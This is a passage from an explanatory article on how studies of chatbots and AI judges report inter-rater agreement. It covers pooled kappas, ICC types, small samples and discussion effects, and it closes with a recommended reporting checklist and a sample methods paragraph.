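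| How the team handled disagreements | 30% |
| Number of items used to calculate agreement | 17% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | just under 10% |
| A power analysis | 0% |

The median number of raters is three. Among papers that state they had more than one rater, 51% report agreement. Because 23% of papers don't give the number of raters, at most about 217 can state that they had more than one, and about 110 of those report agreement. About 130 papers report agreement in total, so if both percentages are right, about 20 report it without saying how many raters they had.

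A power analysis calculates how many items a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The median study had 170 rated items. Suppose two chatbots each wrote 85 of them, and each chatbot's scores had a standard deviation of one point. The true difference between the chatbots would have to be about 0.43 points for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a gain of 0.11, like the one for Qwen3.6-Plus in the first section, would take about 1,300 replies from each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answered the same prompts.

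The audit's own classifications aren't very reliable. On the five papers that everyone read, three of the readers matched the two lead authors' agreed answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Random mistakes hardly affect a share near 50%, because wrong yeses and wrong noes roughly cancel. But they tend to inflate a share near zero, so the rarest practices may be rarer than the table shows. The readers also gave credit for any information, however vague.

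The audit covers only computational linguistics conferences, so it can't show how well medical journals do. But some of the health studies in earlier sections have similar gaps. For example, the study of bowlegs and knock knees doesn't make clear whether three or five surgeons scored each reply.

### Is reporting getting better?

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of a single quality, such as fluency. For 279 of these, the researchers had not defined the quality, and for 311 they had not printed the question that raters answered. When Howcroft and colleagues tried to work out what each team had measured, they found 15 meanings of "fluency", including grammatical correctness, readability and sounding human. If two papers each report a kappa for fluency,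 their raters may have answered quite different questions.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, tried to fill such gaps by writing to the authors. They found 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 with evaluations suitable for repeating, but fewer than 5% had enough public information to do so. They got replies about only 39% of the papers, and many of the people who replied couldn't help, most often because they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. In the end, they had complete details for 15 papers, or 13%, and found errors or other flaws in five of the six experiments they chose from these.

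The number of raters was unclear in 59 of those 116 papers, or 51%, compared with 23% in the newer audit. Reporting seems to have improved somewhat, although the two teams selected their papers differently.

Some researchers now leave out human raters. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation for keywords. They found 19 papers with an AI judge in 2023 and 224 in 2025. Of all the papers with an AI judge, 38.6% report no human evaluation.

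This figure may be too high because the keyword search may have missed some human evaluations. When Schmidtová and colleagues tested the search on 51 papers that people had read, it found 82.4% of what it should have found. If it missed human evaluations at the same rate in papers with an AI judge, about 25% of those papers would actually have no human evaluation. But a human evaluation doesn't always include a check of the judge. Only about 53% of the papers with an AI judge both report a human evaluation and mention validating or manually checking the model's output.

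Schmidtová and colleagues also tried to extract agreement values and numbers of raters automatically, but left them out of their results because the search missed too many and papers reported them too inconsistently. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that use human ratings to check an AI judge, even though readers of those papers particularly need to know how reliable the ratings are.

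### Which kappa, and which ICC?

A result such as "kappa = 0.6" is hard to interpret without the coefficient's full name. Changing only the weights raised kappa for raters A and B from 0.52 to 0.72, but a reader who found these values in two different papers could easily conclude that the second team had better raters.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tested AI judges for ChatInvent, a research assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts scored its answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clear structure and whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope. Each of the first three qualities was scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers say they used weighted kappa because 0 and 0.5 are more similar than 0 and 1. Linear and quadratic weights both treat the scores this way,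 so readers can't tell from this explanation which weights were used.

Neither set of weights suits the fourth quality, because the experts labeled each answer as below, on or above target, and the two outer labels describe opposite failures rather than the worst and best answers. Granqvist and colleagues point this out. They also report that individual experts marked anywhere from 1 to 13 of the 30 answers "below target". This range is more useful than the low kappa because it shows that the experts interpreted the label very differently and that the team should rewrite its definition.

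An ICC reported without its type can be even more misleading. Santhanam and Shaikh's ICC of 0.59 for readability probably describes the average of 40 people's ratings. A team that read it as the reliability of one person's ratings would expect an ICC of 0.81 for the average of three raters. If the 0.59 is for 40 people, the ICC for three would be only about 0.10.

### One coefficient for several qualities

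Granqvist and colleagues report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, but kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three qualities. The four values average only about 0.3. They explain that the overall value is higher because they pooled the scores for all four qualities, which makes differences between the qualities count as agreement.

Suppose two people check 100 replies for politeness and for the presence of a source. Each calls 90% of the replies polite and finds a source in 10%, but their answers are otherwise unrelated. They match on about 82% of the replies for each question, which is the rate expected by chance, so both kappas are 0. If we put each person's 200 answers into one table, each says yes half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. Kappa is higher only because both people find politeness more often than sources.

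The same effect raises the kappa of 0.51 in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, which combines 23 yes-or-no questions. Some of these nearly always have the same answer, since almost every paper names the qualities that people rated and none reports a power analysis. Suppose two readers answered at random without opening a paper, saying yes for each of the 20 main kinds of information as often as papers give it. They would match about 69% of the time, and their pooled kappa would be about 0.32. The researchers pooled the questions because they considered estimates for single questions too unstable. That is reasonable with five papers, but more shared papers would have been a better solution.

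Pooling can also hide how well raters agree on the quality that matters most. Someone who saw only the pooled figure of 0.54 for ChatInvent might trust the experts' ratings of relevance about as much as their ratings of completeness. Granqvist and colleagues sensibly advise readers to interpret the AI judge's agreement with people separately for each quality.

### Ten conversations

In *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays users who talk to chatbots. Three graduate students each rated ten conversations from 1 to 5 to check whether these simulated users behaved like people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for coherent goals, 0.65 for natural interaction and 0.61 for realistic behavior. Li and colleagues call the agreement substantial and report an average of 0.68, although the three values average 0.66.

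They give no confidence intervals. With only ten conversations, a rough 95% interval for the 0.72 would run from about 0.4 to 1, so the students' agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to perfect. As in *ESC-Skills*, Fleiss' kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements were large or small.

Readers can check the first kappa against the published averages. The 30 scores for coherent goals have a mean of 4.53 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The only whole-number scores that fit are eighteen 5s, ten 4s and two 3s. If all three students rated the same ten conversations, those scores can produce a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 or 0.75, depending on how they were distributed, but no value in between. Li and colleagues may have calculated a different kappa, such as an average over pairs of raters. Publishing the 30 scores would have let readers check this.

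In Li and colleagues' main study, three raters and an AI judge scored conversations for 40 combinations of user and task. Li and colleagues revised the scoring criteria twice, and the judge's quadratic kappa with the raters rose from 0.44 to 0.56 and then to 0.59. They compared the judge with each rater separately and averaged the results, but used the raters' average score to measure the judge's error. They state this clearly, so readers can't confuse the two methods.

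The published evaluations don't report how well the raters agreed with one another. If the raters' kappa was about 0.60, the judge did about as well as another person would have, but if it was 0.80, the judge did much worse. The raters may also have become more consistent as the criteria became more detailed, which would have raised the judge's kappa even if the judge had not improved.

### One rater for each record

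At the other extreme, Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, had people label 12,980 records from a retailer's chatbot, but couldn't measure agreement at all. Four trained raters divided up the records, so each record has only one human label. The labels included what the customer wanted, with 156 detailed options, and which products the conversation was about. The best AI judge's agreement with these labels, calculated for each category and then averaged, was 0.93. (The paper calls this measure F1.)

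Kumar M and colleagues state that they can't calculate agreement between raters, and that the 0.93 measures agreement with the available labels rather than with a consensus. Readers can still estimate a minimum for agreement between raters if they assume that the F1 score is close to the match rate and that the judge would have matched any of the four people on 93% of the records. Two people can differ on a record only if at least one of them differs from the judge, so they would differ on at most 14% of the records and agree on at least 86%.

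That reasoning fails if the raters saw the judge's labels first, since they may then have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves. The paper reports that the raters didn't know which model they were checking, but not whether they saw its labels, and this omission makes the 0.93 much harder to interpret.

Having a second person label 500 randomly chosen records would have increased the work by about 4% and let the team estimate percent agreement to within about three percentage points. Measuring agreement on the rare categories would have required a larger or more targeted sample.

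The overlap must also resemble the rest of the data, as Artstein requires. If raters share the first 50 replies and discuss them every day, they may agree well on those 50 but less on the next 1,000. It is safer to spread shared replies across the whole rating period without telling the raters which ones are shared. Only 17% of the papers in the 2026 audit give the number of items behind their agreement value, so readers of the others usually can't tell whether the value covers all the ratings or a small part of them.

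### Agreement after discussion

Raters often discuss their disagreements before settling on final labels. This can improve the labels, but agreement calculated afterwards doesn't show how consistently people apply the instructions on their own. A and B disagreed on 31 of their 100 replies. If they talked and settled 20 of these, they would match on 89 replies and their kappa would rise from 0.52 to about 0.83, but they might still disagree just as often on the next 100.

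Howcroft and colleagues measured agreement for individuals and for pairs. Nine of them classified papers alone, then worked in pairs that had to agree on a joint answer. Alpha was higher among four pairs than among the nine individuals for all seven questions they tested. On the type of rating scale, for example, it rose from 0.39 to 0.51. They warn that the figures aren't directly comparable because the numbers of raters differ, but one would expect an increase, since two people can correct each other's oversights.

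If pairs will do all the rating, a paper should report the alpha for pairs, calculated from the joint answers of pairs that worked separately from one another. If individuals will do the rest of the rating, it should report the alpha for individuals. A team that discusses its disagreements should therefore save the original ratings, calculate agreement from those, and say how many labels the discussion changed.

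### What to report

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* recommends a short methods passage and gives one for its own study as an example. The passage is useful, but it shows how easily reporting errors happen. It reports 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions, while the main text has 81% and 0.51.

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form that can help researchers report their evaluations more fully. Researchers can fill it in online and attach it to a paper. The form asks how many outputs people rated for each system, how the team chose them, who the raters were, what training they had and whether any of the researchers took part. For each quality rated, it also asks for the exact question, the scale, how the team combined the scores, how they measured agreement and the resulting value. Because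 each quality has its own section, poor agreement on one is harder to hide. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the study begins, as a public record of the plan.

However, the form has no separate questions about the details that make a coefficient interpretable. A researcher could answer the two questions about agreement with "kappa" and "0.6". A paper should therefore also give:

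- the number of ratings per item, and which raters scored which items
- the items used to calculate agreement, how the team chose them, and whether the ratings come from before any discussion
- the full name of the coefficient, including the weights, the distance or the type of ICC
- a separate value for each quality, and for each chatbot if the team wants to compare replies by the same chatbot
- a confidence interval, and whether the team resampled replies, conversations or raters
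- percent agreement, and how often each rater used each score
- the reliability of the scores that the results use, whether these are single ratings, averages or majority votes
- any ratings that are missing or that the team excluded, and why

If the study uses an AI judge, the paper should report the judge's agreement with individual raters next to the raters' agreement with one another. The most useful addition is a file of anonymized individual ratings, because readers can then calculate almost any statistic the paper leaves out.

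All this takes less space than it might seem. Here is a sample paragraph for an invented study with 200 replies and three raters:

> Chatbots X and Y answered the same 100 questions about medication. A pilot study suggested that 100 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in helpfulness. Three pharmacists, none of whom had worked on either chatbot, rated all 200 replies for helpfulness (1 to 5) and safety (safe or unsafe). After practicing on 20 other replies, they worked independently, without knowing which chatbot had written each reply. No ratings are missing, and the pharmacists did not discuss or change any of them. For helpfulness, pairs of raters gave the same score 42% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances was 0.54 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.61), or 0.53 for X alone and 0.52 for Y alone. The results use the average of the three scores,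 which had a reliability of 0.79 (0.73 to 0.83; two-way ICC for absolute agreement). The raters' averages were 3.9, 3.7 and 3.5. X averaged 3.9 and Y 3.5, a difference of 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6). For safety, the raters called 9, 7 and 11 replies unsafe. Five replies had three unsafe ratings, three had two, and six had one. Nominal alpha was 0.65 (0.43 to 0.84). By majority vote, three of X's replies and five of Y's were unsafe. The intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the questions, which kept both replies to each question and all their ratings together. They apply only to these three raters. The instructions, individual ratings and code are available online.
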